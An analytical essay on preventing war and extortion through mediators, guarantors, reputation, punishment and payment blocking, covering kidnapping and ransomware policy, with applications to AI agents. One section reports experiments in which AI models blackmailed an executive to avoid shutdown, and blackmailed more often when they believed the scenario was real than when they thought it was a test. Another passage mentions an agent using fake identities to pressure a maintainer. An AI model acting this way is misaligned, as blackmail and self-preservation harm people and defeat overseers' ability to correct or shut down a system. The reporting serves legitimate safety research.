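Suppose the countries know each other's costs of war but not each other's strength. If a procedure never leads to war, a weak country risks nothing by claiming to be strong, so it must get as much as a strong one. The settlement therefore has to satisfy the strongest version of each country. Let P_A be the chance of victory that the strongest possible A expects, averaged over all the opponents it might face, and define P_B in the same way. A procedure that always avoids war exists only if

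c_A + c_B ≥ P_A + P_B − 1.

In the earlier dispute, where A didn't know whether B was weak or strong, A put its average chance of winning at 0.6, and a strong B also expected to win with probability 0.6. Their combined costs were 0.2, just enough to meet the condition, and A and both types of B would have accepted an even split. War still broke out because A could name its own terms and gambled on getting more. A third party with the sole right to make a proposal would have prevented it.

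When the costs of fighting are too low to keep the peace, an outsider can still do so by adding the shortfall to the prize. Fey and Ramsay warn that this subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize. A standing offer to pay it would also give agents a reason to start disputes.

Uncertainty about costs is less of an obstacle to peace. If both sides agree that A would win with probability 0.6, a split of 0.6 to 0.4 is better than war for both, whatever their costs. But under that split, an agent gets nothing extra for being more willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay prove that more resolute countries can expect better results than less resolute ones only if there is some chance of war.

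This assumes that both sides start with the same probabilities and agree on how strength affects the chances of winning. In its research agenda, the Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that the sides could leave these estimates to a third party working from public data, and asks what would make both sides trust that third party.

### How a mediator can help without force

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) finds that a mediator who can only make suggestions may prevent as many wars as an arbitrator who can impose terms.

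In an example using their formulas, A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Each is strong with probability 0.4 and knows only its own strength. Two equally matched sides expect 0.4 each from war. If a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side expects 0.6 and the weak side 0.2. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength therefore expects 0.52. Two strong sides would together want at least 1.04, which is more than the prize is worth, so no procedure can always prevent war. If the only proposal were an even split, strong sides would refuse it and war would follow in 64 per cent of disputes.

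The best mediator proceeds like this:

1. Each side tells the mediator in private whether it is strong.
2. If both say they are weak, the mediator proposes an even split.
3. If only one says it is strong, the mediator proposes 0.6 for that side three quarters of the time and an even split otherwise.
4. If both say they are strong, the mediator proposes an even split 37.5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it quits, and they fight.

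A strong side that receives a proposal for an even split can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. With these probabilities, the two are equally likely, so war is worth 0.5 on average, the same as the split, and the strong side has no reason to refuse. It would fight if it knew the opponent was weak. A weak side gets 0.47 on average whether or not it tells the truth, because posing as strong brings better terms but also a risk of fighting a strong opponent. War breaks out in only 10 per cent of disputes.

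An arbitrator would do no better than the mediator. It would give a strong side 0.575 against a weak one, which is the average of the mediator's two proposals. Direct talks do worse in this example. If the two sides each send one message at the same time, a strong side learns when its opponent is weak and insists on 0.6. This makes lying more tempting, so talks between two sides that both claim to be strong have to fail more often, and the risk of war rises to 13.3 per cent.

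The mediator must keep what it hears confidential and must actually quit when the procedure requires it. Quitting is awkward for a mediator who wants peace, because it means walking away from two sides that would both accept an even split. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, had objected to earlier models of this kind, arguing that no real mediator would deliberately allow a conflict it could prevent. Hörner and his co-authors offer evidence that mediators and disputants see the value of being able to quit, but concede that without a commitment to do so, a mediator may be no more useful than direct talks. A program could follow a rule for quitting more reliably than a diplomat, as long as its operator couldn't restart the talks.

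### When a mediator is believed

The mediator in this model knows only what the two sides tell it. Many real mediators have other sources, such as intelligence services, and try to persuade one side that the other will fight. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The leader didn't believe the warning, and Britain fought. In 1999 Russia sent Viktor Chernomyrdin to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic. Russia told Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest proposals.

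Kydd attributes the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have given the same warning whether or not it was true. A neutral mediator that only wants to avoid war has the same problem, because telling both sides that their opponent will fight makes both more likely to concede. Russia leaned towards Serbia, so it would have had no reason to talk Serbia into an unnecessary concession. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little, so the case is less convincing than the argument itself.

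A mediator that doesn't share the listener's interests can still be believed if it would be penalized for lying. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic mediators face a greater penalty for deception because their media are more likely to expose it. Operators of an AI mediator could create a similar penalty by publishing its records after each dispute, but agents that expect to meet again would then have less reason to tell it the truth.

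Kydd's argument also implies that in extortion, an intermediary that only wants to prevent harm will advise the target to pay, and will describe the threatener as determined even when it isn't. The target has even more reason to be careful with an intermediary that earns its fee only if a payment goes through.

### Guarantors and peacekeepers

Two sides may both know of a good settlement but be unable to rely on each other to keep it, and information doesn't help with that. The problem is severe in civil wars, where a peace deal usually requires at least one side to give up its army. The political scientist Barbara Walter argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that fighters refuse to disarm because they would be defenceless if the other side cheated. An outside power can protect them while they disarm.

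Walter found that between 1940 and 1990, negotiations ended 55 per cent of wars between states but only 20 per cent of civil wars. Civil war negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. This was true whatever the fighters' initial goals, ideology or ethnicity. The perfect record may overstate how much guarantees help, because there were few guaranteed settlements and outside powers may only offer guarantees when the two sides are already close to a deal.

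Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, estimated how peacekeepers affect the chance that a conflict within a country starts, escalates, continues or returns. They then simulated the years 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. In the simulation with $200 billion of spending and strong mandates, there was up to two thirds less major armed conflict than without peacekeepers, and 150,000 lives were saved at a cost of about $1.3 million each.

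These results come from a simulation, which assumes that the estimated effects are causal and would hold in places where the UN didn't send anyone. The UN doesn't choose its missions at random, so the estimates are too high if it prefers easy cases and too low if it goes where the danger is greatest. Gilligan and Sergenti (2008), in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?*, tried to correct for this by comparing countries that received a mission with similar ones that didn't. They found that missions sent after a civil war had ended helped to prevent another, but they found no effect from missions sent during the fighting. The case for guarantors is therefore stronger for keeping a peace than for imposing one.

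A guarantee can also cause a war if only one side believes in it. If B counts on a guarantor's support while A expects the guarantor to stay away, their combined overconfidence may outweigh the losses they expect from war, and then no division will satisfy both.

Guarantors of deals between AI agents would have to decide which agreements to enforce. A guarantor that enforces everything both parties have signed will also enforce payments promised under threat. Human courts refuse to enforce contracts made under duress, and guarantors would need a similar rule to avoid helping extortionists.

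### What reputation rewards

Agents that expect to meet again can punish each other's bad conduct without a guarantor. A target can also refuse the first demand to discourage later ones. But the threatener can carry out its first threat to make later ones credible.

The payoffs in the one-shot threat game imply that a threatener gains more from a reputation than a target does. If the threatener carries out the threat, a target that refused loses 25, which is 15 more than it would have lost by yielding. If one refusal stopped all later threats, the target would save 10 each time, so refusing would be worthwhile if it expected more than 1.5 further threats. The threatener loses 4 by carrying out its threat, but if this made later targets yield, it would gain 10 from each, so it needs to expect only more than 0.4 further encounters.

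If each encounter leads to another with probability d, the expected number of further encounters is d / (1 − d). The threatener has reason to build a reputation when d is above 0.29, but the target has reason to do so only when d is above 0.6. Between those values, repetition helps only the threatener. Threatening greater harm raises the target's threshold and leaves the threatener's unchanged. Above 0.6, both may hold out to protect their reputations, and the threatener then carries out one threat after another until one of them gives up.

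A known end date should in theory stop reputation from making threats credible. A threatener has no reason to protect its reputation in the last encounter, so nobody believes its threat there. It then has nothing to protect in the encounter before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter. But in 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that reputation can still work if targets think there is a small chance that the threatener enjoys carrying out threats, because an ordinary threatener then gains by imitating one that does.

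A third party that keeps records can affect which reputations are worth having. Publishing a list of broken agreements makes cheating less attractive. But the record-keeper should keep private which agents have paid extortionists, because other extortionists could use that information to choose targets. The record-keeper can't stop threateners from advertising their own record of carrying out threats.

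Records also need enough detail to be fair. An agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat helps other agents, but a simple list of its past moves makes it look like a cheat itself. A longer record can show how its partner had behaved earlier, and how that partner's partners had behaved. Tewolde and colleagues explain that this information helps to identify agents that leave others to punish cheats.

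### Agents that can be copied, renamed or replaced

A reputation only matters if it stays attached to whoever will make the next decision. People can change their names too, but for software it may take almost no effort. An agent that cheats under one name can return under another, so others have to treat every newcomer with suspicion. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. For example, they may have to leave a deposit or accept worse terms until they have built a record.

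If agents can change their names, reputation deters extortion less but stays nearly as useful to extortionists, because an agent can drop a name that others distrust and keep one that others fear. A threatener could even use twenty names, carry out a few threats under each, and keep only those that frighten targets into giving in.

When agents are copies of one another, the behaviour of one is evidence about the rest. If a thousand copies share a policy, one copy that gives up 4 units of payoff to demonstrate it can make all thousand more credible. This works whether the policy is to refuse extortion or to carry out threats. But copies don't always behave alike, so the demonstration is weaker evidence than it seems. Copies can also create a long record of good conduct by trading with each other.

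An owner may also replace the model behind a name while the record stays the same. The new model then inherits trust or distrust that it didn't earn. A record-keeper could reset the record whenever the model changes, but frequent updates would then leave most agents with almost no history. Identity systems that link agents to accountable owners would reduce these problems, mainly because owners can't change their own identity as easily as they can rename a program.

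### Language models under different institutions

Besides contracts, Tewolde and colleagues tested repetition, reputation and mediators with the same six language models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, a trust game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower bidder earns a bonus at the other's expense. In the repeated games, another round followed with probability 0.8, and players could see the last three rounds.

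Reputation worked worst. Models that changed partners every round and saw each partner's recent moves averaged 32 on the earlier scale, where 100 means that everybody cooperates. Adding information about the partners' earlier partners, which should help in theory, lowered the average to 23. Models that played repeatedly with the same partner averaged 59. The models often defected before anyone had a history. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that free-riding is easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors may be enough to undermine cooperation across the whole group.

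The mediators in this study had more power than a diplomat because players could delegate their moves to them. Each mediator was a published set of rules that chose the move based on how many players had delegated. As with contracts, the models proposed mediators and voted for one. Mediation was of limited use to an agent that didn't understand it. Gemini 3 Flash scored above 85, with or without reasoning, while GPT-4o scored 24. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move and still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

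When the researchers simulated changing populations, as they had for contracts, the average reached 99 with repetition and 100 with mediation, but fell to 2 without any institution. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation. All these games offered gains from cooperation, and none contained an explicit threat or hidden strength. The mediator was trustworthy by design, and nobody could return under a new name.

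*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested sanctions, which Tewolde and colleagues did not. Models played a repeated game about a common fund, in which they could choose an institution and spend their own resources to reward or penalise others. Some ordinary models kept up high levels of cooperation, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series struggled to cooperate. The power to punish therefore doesn't produce cooperation by itself, at least among models of that generation.

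### Trust and capture

A third party becomes a danger if one side bribes, hacks or takes control of it, and the harm depends on its job. A mediator that leaks what it hears stops being useful, because weak sides will no longer admit weakness in private. If both sides expect everything to leak, mediation works no better than direct talks, and in the illustration above the risk of war rises from 10 per cent to at least 13.3 per cent. A leak does more damage if the mediator has also seen a side's plans or weak points.

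A captured guarantor is especially dangerous because it has persuaded someone to disarm. Suppose B expects a payoff of 0.25 from war and 0.4 from a guaranteed settlement, but would get nothing if it disarmed and the guarantor betrayed it. B should sign if it thinks the guarantor is at least 62.5 per cent likely to be honest. If betrayal would instead leave B with a payoff of −2, for example because its rival would destroy it, the guarantor has to be about 94 per cent reliable. Agents that would lose the most from betrayal therefore need the most trustworthy guarantor, and may be unable to find one. A captured record-keeper could sell clean histories, or threaten honest agents with bad ones.

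Giving the three jobs to different bodies would limit the damage. Hörner and colleagues' result makes this more practical, since a mediator that handles only information doesn't need an army or control of anyone's computers. Several guarantors could share the enforcement, so that an attacker would have to corrupt more than one. But each guarantor might then leave the difficult work to the others. Rivals could also each appoint an adviser to examine the same evidence. Kydd's argument implies that each side would have reason to believe its own adviser's warning that the other will fight.

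Companies that supply AI models would be obvious candidates to mediate between agents because they already run the systems and hold many of the records, but they may have a stake in the outcome. A company whose model represents one party has the same credibility problem as Haig. If its model represents both, a single flaw or intrusion could affect both parties and the mediator.

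## Making threats unprofitable through punishment, tracing and blocked payments

Legal punishment is probably the main reason extortion is rare today, as Baumann suggests. *Research priorities for preventing threats* also raises the possibility of stopping payments from reaching the threatener.

Punishing threateners and blocking payments both raise the share of targets that must yield for threats to be profitable. In the earlier illustration, where a successful threat brings in 10, threats are profitable if more than 36 per cent of targets yield. An expected punishment of 3 raises this threshold to 57 per cent, and halving the gain by blocking payments raises it to 56 per cent. Authorities have to catch the threatener to punish it, but they can block a payment by controlling the target, which is usually easier to find. However, the target suffers if the threatener carries out the threat.

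Tracing matters most when threateners have little to lose, because a larger penalty can't then make up for a low chance of conviction. Expected punishment is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If the authorities convict 10 per cent of threateners, an expected punishment of 3 requires a penalty of 30. A threatener that can lose only money, and has only 20, expects to lose at most 2. If better tracing let the authorities convict 45 per cent, the same 20 would produce an expected punishment of 9, and no threat would be profitable.

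The effect of a blocked payment depends on what the threatener does next. If the authorities later recover half of every ransom, threats are profitable when more than 56 per cent of targets pay. If banks instead block half of all ransoms, and the threatener treats a missing payment as a refusal, threats are profitable only when more than 71 per cent of targets try to pay. Blocking payments this way deters threats better, but half of the targets that try to pay suffer the threatened harm anyway.

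### Penalties that encourage worse crimes

A heavier penalty for extortion can make extortionists more dangerous. If kidnapping carries the same sentence as murder, a kidnapper has no legal reason to spare a hostage who could later give evidence. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examined kidnappings in Italy between 1960 and 2012. Hostage deaths became more common after Italy increased the penalty for kidnapping, and the trend reversed after it increased the penalty for murder.

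Penalties for making a threat should therefore be low enough that carrying it out can be punished much more heavily. They should also increase with the threatened harm. Otherwise a threatener with poor credibility could threaten something far worse at no extra legal risk.

### Italy's freeze on families' assets

In March 1991 Italy passed a law that froze the assets of kidnap victims and their close relatives and made negotiating with the kidnappers a crime, according to The Irish Times' *The ransom option*. Official figures in that article suggest the law worked very well. Kidnappers seized 631 people from 1969 to 1991, and only 38 more by the time they took the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini in the late 1990s.

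But most of the decline came before the law. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, Barbieri and Mete (2021) built a database of Italian kidnappings from police records and published case histories. They counted 511 kidnappings from 1974 to 1984, or 46 a year, but only about ten a year from 1985 to 1994. Individual magistrates had sometimes frozen families' assets before 1991, so asset freezes did not begin with the law. Even so, Barbieri and Mete consider the law a weak explanation on its own.

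Several other things changed at about the same time. The 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia behind most of the kidnappings, could make money more easily from the drug trade. Convicted kidnappers lost prison privileges unless they cooperated, and the police and the Carabinieri, Italy's military police, began to coordinate their work. At Luino in northern Italy, armed officers killed all four members of a gang before it could carry out a planned kidnapping. Barbieri and Mete also emphasise that kidnappings had become an electoral embarrassment to a weak government, which then tolerated them less.

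The kidnapping of Cesare Casella shows why families kept looking for ways to pay. His captors cut their demand from eight billion lire to one billion (about €1 million in 2021 money). The family paid in August 1988, but the captors called the payment a first instalment and demanded more. A magistrate froze the relatives' bank accounts, which the law did not yet require, and eventually had armed officers ambush the kidnappers at a second handover. Casella freed himself after 743 days. Barbieri and Mete report that such freezes often destroyed families' trust in the magistrates and led them to look for other intermediaries.

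Payments probably continued after 1991, and Barbieri and Mete think that parts of the state were secretly paying intermediaries while officials announced that such payments had stopped. Soffiantini's captors held him for 237 days and cut off part of each ear. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reported that they still collected five billion lire, half their demand.

The freeze might also shorten kidnappings. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, model a kidnapper who decides each day whether to take the family's current offer or wait for a better one. Waiting brings more money if the family can gradually sell property, but it also gives the police another day to find the hostage. Freezing the family's assets should make waiting less attractive by preventing those sales.

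Detotto and his co-authors tested this on 134 people who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. They found no significant effect in their main model. Their second model adjusts for the fact that kidnappings had been getting longer for decades. In that model, a kidnapping after the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day as the trend would predict. In the paper's introduction, they mention only that kidnappings became significantly shorter, which overstates their mixed results. Only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law, and these tended to be either very short or very long. They suggest that some kidnappers hurried to get cash before the authorities noticed, while some families needed extra time to collect money secretly from friends.

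The sample also leaves out 28 victims who died, so it can't show whether the freeze caused any deaths. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude more generally in *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less common but may affect how many hostages die and how long the others are held.

### Governments that refuse to pay for hostages

The United States and Britain say they make no concessions to terrorists who take hostages, while several other European governments reportedly pay. If refusing to pay deters kidnappers, they should take fewer Americans and Britons than they would if the US and British governments paid.

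Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found evidence that terrorists' past success in negotiations encourages more kidnappings. They grouped countries by how often each made concessions, and used a model in which the underlying rate of kidnappings can shift at particular dates. They estimated that past success encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

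The groups differ less in practice than their reputations suggest. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, reports that from 2001 to 2013 somebody made concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases involving American hostages and 23.8 per cent of cases involving hostages from ten countries known for paying. The American policy binds only the government, so families and employers can pay, and other governments can make concessions for an American's release.

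Other researchers doubt that kidnappers choose victims by nationality. Jenkins summarises a 2015 study by Loertscher and Milton, who found that jihadist groups mostly seized whoever was available. France had a reputation for paying, yet kidnappings of its citizens did not noticeably increase. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the think tank New America of 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped. The United States had 225 hostages, Italy 148, France 143 and Britain 137. These counts can't rule out deterrence, because they don't account for how many people from each country live or travel in dangerous places, and the American total might have been higher without its policy.

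There is clearer evidence that hostages fare worse after capture if their governments refuse to pay. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81 per cent of those from the European Union (excluding Britain) went free, compared with 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. In Loertscher and Milton's data, jihadist groups executed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of those from other Western countries. Refusal to pay is probably only part of the reason, because these groups were at war with the United States and sometimes wanted a public killing more than money. But most French hostages came home even though France was also an enemy of these groups.

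In 2010, France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French deaths in New America's data, 12 came after the failed raid that marked this change. At least five of those 12 people died in rescue attempts or were murdered in reprisal for attempted or threatened raids, so the increase reflects the use of force as well as the refusal to pay.

If concessions increase kidnappings by 64 to 87 per cent, refusing them reduces kidnappings by 39 to 47 per cent. New America found that 43 per cent of American hostages had died, remained in captivity or were unaccounted for, compared with 19 per cent of all Western hostages. If policy alone explained that gap, refusal would have to prevent about 56 per cent of kidnappings to leave fewer people dead, captive or missing, which is more than the estimated reduction. This rough calculation understates the case for refusal, though,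 because policy explains only part of the gap and ransoms also pay for attacks on people who were never hostages.

Punishing kidnappers seems to work better than refusing to pay them. In the early 1970s, Brazil's government released prisoners in exchange for kidnapped diplomats. The governments of Uruguay and Argentina refused to, but companies in Argentina paid huge ransoms. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries after the authorities crushed the groups responsible, often with torture and killings. Jenkins doesn't recommend those methods, but he points out that kidnapping is also uncommon in the United States, where families routinely pay and the police usually catch the kidnappers. A large expected punishment can deter kidnappers even if nearly every target gives in.

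### Why victims pay in secret

A refusal policy requires each victim to bear a loss to protect people who might otherwise become victims later. In the illustration, a target that is sure the threat is real saves 15 by paying, so a fine for paying changes its decision only if the expected fine exceeds 15. If one secret payment in five is discovered, the fine has to be above 75. When the victim is somebody's child, hardly any fine would be high enough to deter the parents, and Jenkins notes that many people would find prosecuting them repugnant.

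Both sides want to hide the payment, the victim to avoid punishment and embarrassment, and the threatener to make the money harder for the police to trace. A ban on payments can even give the threatener new leverage, because the threatener can demand a second payment in exchange for not reporting the first.

Secret payments also weaken the policy's effect on future threateners, who can't tell a real refusal from a hidden deal. In 1971 guerrillas in Uruguay released the British ambassador after eight months, and many people saw this as a victory for refusing to negotiate. In 2002 a newspaper reported that a secret payment of £42,000 had secured his release. During the 1980s the United States secretly sold arms to Iran to free American hostages in Lebanon. Jenkins adds that some terrorists assumed even successful rescues were a cover for ransoms. A government that never pays may therefore get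 little credit for refusing.

### How refusal can raise harm before threats decline

If a refusal policy persuades only some targets to refuse, threateners may carry out more threats than before. Suppose that threateners make 100 threats a year and 60 per cent of targets yield, so they carry out the other 40 threats. A new policy reduces the share that yields to 40 per cent. Threats are profitable when more than 36 per cent of targets yield, so threateners still make 100 threats a year but now carry out 60 of them.

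A stricter policy might reduce the share to 20 per cent, which would make threats unprofitable. But threateners need time to learn this, and until they do, they carry out 80 of every 100 threats. The number of threats has to fall below 50 a year before targets suffer less harm than they did without the policy. If threateners have bound themselves to keep threatening whatever targets do, the number may never fall that far.

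Threateners may also switch targets. After Argentina's government refused to meet guerrillas' demands, the guerrillas began to kidnap company executives. They first asked companies to distribute food to the poor, then demanded cash, and the ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected its own officials, but it didn't reduce the total harm.

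A policy is therefore more likely to succeed if it reaches nearly all potential targets at once and helps targets who refuse a threatener's demands. That help can reduce the harm from refusing, as backups do for a company that loses its data, or spread the losses across everyone who benefits from the policy.

### Bans on ransomware payments

Ransomware is unusually hard to make unprofitable. A kidnapper who kills a hostage commits a further act and risks a heavier sentence, but a ransomware gang has usually locked the data before it demands money. If the victim refuses, the gang only has to withhold the key. If carrying out the threat costs the gang nothing and the other figures stay the same, attacks are profitable when just 10 per cent of victims yield.

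Refusing to pay has become common, but the gangs are still in business. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites estimates from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis that victims paid about $820 million in 2025, the second annual decline in a row, and that fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. In the illustration, if 30 per cent of victims yield, the expected punishment would have to be 2 to deter attacks.

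On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* lists hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs among those covered. The ban is not yet law. The government plans to put it in the National Security Bill but has given no timetable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. The government's announcement didn't explain how it would enforce the ban. Help Net Security, citing the BBC, reports that organisations that break the ban would face fines, and that it would also cover demands from gangs that have only stolen data.

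The ban alone may change little for the gangs. In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, held a workshop with 38 security managers, insurers, lawyers and officials. Some thought attacks would continue because most gangs look for any vulnerable system and don't specifically target Britain. British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total, so losing their payments would hardly hurt the gangs.

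Private companies could still pay, and a security executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine expects gangs to target them instead, much as Argentina's guerrillas turned to executives. He also warns that the ban may criminalise desperate victims or leave those who obey it with long and costly disruption. The government has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use its cyber security services. That doesn't solve the problem for a hospital that can't pay and can't treat patients until it restores its records.

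The reporting rules may be more useful than the ban. Medium and large companies would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and tell the authorities if they pay, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. The police could then trace more payments and warn other potential victims. They would also learn how often victims pay, which researchers need to know to judge whether a ban works. Reporting an attack is much easier for victims than refusing to pay, so more of them may obey a reporting rule than a ban, though some will still prefer to hide an attack.

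### Checking payments before they go through

A ban on paying ransoms depends on targets obeying it, whereas a payment system could refuse the transfer even if the target wanted to pay. The system would have to detect extortion, and both the threatener and the frightened target have reason to disguise a ransom as an ordinary purchase.

Even a good test for ransom payments would stop many honest ones. Suppose one transfer in 10,000 is a ransom, and a test catches 90 per cent of ransoms and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other transfers. Among a million transfers, it would catch 90 of the 100 ransoms and flag almost 10,000 honest payments. Few businesses would tolerate a system that permanently refused about 111 honest payments for every ransom it caught.

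A short delay for flagged transfers would burden honest payers less and give the police time to look for the threatener. It could also make the threatener's deadlines harder to enforce. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* by Chan and colleagues also discusses rollbacks, which reverse an agent's actions after something has gone wrong. If the system could reverse a ransom after the danger had passed, the threatener would gain nothing, but a threatener that knew this would demand something irreversible.

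Many demands don't involve money. Kidnappers in Brazil wanted the government to release prisoners, and future AI agents might demand access to computers, control of a weapon or a change in another agent's plans. Each kind of concession would need its own check, and it isn't obvious where to put a check on a promise not to interfere.

### Blackmail by AI models

AI systems have made threats in experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent.

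In the original scenario, the company planned to replace the model, and the company's new direction conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Many models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers removed the conflict but kept the plan. When they removed both, none did. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

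Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. An agent that expects punishment only when somebody is watching would behave this way, but so would a model that reasons differently about fiction.

These results are historical, since newer models have replaced the ones tested. The scenarios also left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The experiment still shows that changing an agent's circumstances can turn blackmail on or off without retraining it. It provides little evidence about deterrence, because the researchers didn't vary the chance that someone would catch and punish the blackmailer.

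### Linking agents to people who can be punished

A court can't imprison a program, and deleting one copy may mean nothing to an agent with many others. Punishment works more reliably if it reaches the person or firm responsible for the agent. Chan and colleagues call the technical link between an agent and a legal identity "identity binding". For extortion, it could work as follows:

1. A trusted body checks who owns or operates an agent and issues a credential that others can verify.
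2. The agent attaches the credential to its messages, contracts and payments. The credential need not reveal the owner's name.
3. A target that receives a threat takes the signed message to a court or regulator.
4. The court has the trusted body identify the owner, then orders compensation or a penalty.

With a penalty of 20 and a 10 per cent chance of tracing the owner, the expected punishment is 2. If identity binding raises that chance to 60 per cent, the expected punishment rises to 12 and extortion is no longer profitable, even if every target yields.

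Threateners will try to avoid using their own credentials. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. Fake identities make an agent harder to trace and can make one agent look like several people who want the same thing. A platform could counter this by requiring every account to show a credential and revealing when several accounts share an owner. A threatener could still steal somebody else's credential, and an owner could claim that their own had been stolen.

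A marketplace can exclude agents without credentials, but an agent can send threats without joining a marketplace. It still needs some way to collect what it demands, so checking the identity of whoever receives a large payment may catch more extortionists than checking the sender of every message. These checks would also give whoever runs the payment system a great deal of information about everyone else's business, which would be valuable to an extortionist.

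### Law-following AI and liability

Identity binding helps only after an agent has made a threat. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse actions that would break a broad set of laws, even when their principals order those actions. Human accomplices sometimes refuse to commit crimes, and sometimes testify about them later, partly because they fear prison. An obedient AI agent has no such fear, so it could make organised extortion easier. An agent that refuses to take part would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces human accomplices, and make it harder for its principal to threaten anyone.

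Such an agent would have to tell extortion from lawful pressure, such as a creditor's threat to sue or a union's threat to strike. Threatening to reveal a true and embarrassing fact is often blackmail, although publishing it may be legal. Laws differ between countries, and a government can legalise its own threats. Criminals could avoid the restriction by using a model without it or by retraining one whose weights are public.

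Liability gives developers and owners a financial reason to prevent threats and leaves the method to them. If a firm has to pay for the harm its agents cause, it benefits from testing them, limiting their access and insuring against mistakes. But a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose a firm with assets of 100 deploys an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm worth 10,000. The expected harm is 100, but the firm expects to pay only 1.

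The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution in which courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. The firm would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while it still had money. This would not work if an agent's first serious threat were also its worst, because courts would have no earlier case to penalise.

### Threats beyond the reach of the law

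All of these proposals need an authority that can force the threatener or its owner to obey. Britain can fine one of its hospitals for paying a ransom, but most of the gangs that attack Britain are based in Russia, according to the British government, and British courts have little power over them. Courts would have similarly little power over threats between two states, or between two AI systems more powerful than any court. If an agent has escaped its owner's control, there may be no one to sue.

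Other agents can still try to punish the threatener, for example by refusing to trade with it. In the illustration, if ten agents each impose a loss of 0.9, the expected punishment is 9 and extortion is no longer profitable. But punishing also leaves the punisher worse off, so each agent would prefer the others to do it. The United Nations agreement that Baumann suggests could help them settle which acts deserve punishment and who should respond. Without a recognised judge, however, a punishment looks much like a hostile act, and the threatener may retaliate.

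Refusing or blocking payment requires less power over the threatener than punishment does. A government can stop its own agencies from paying a foreign gang that it can't arrest, and a developer can do the same with its own agents. But when the law can't reach the threatener, the targets bear most of the burden of deterrence, and a target that faces a catastrophe has a strong reason to give in anyway.

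## Shifts in power and the value of peace

Two agents may keep a bargain that no court can enforce if neither expects to gain by breaking it. This is harder when one of them is growing stronger, because it will be able to demand better terms later, whatever it promises today. Its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning, which scholars call preventive war.

This example simplifies an argument in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose a prize yields 1 in each of two periods. The winner of a war keeps the prize from then on, and war costs each side 0.1. The declining side would win with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.3 later.

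The declining side can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 if it fights now. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period, the whole yield. In the second period it could expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so its rival has no reason to offer more than that. Waiting is worth at most 1.2, so the declining side fights.

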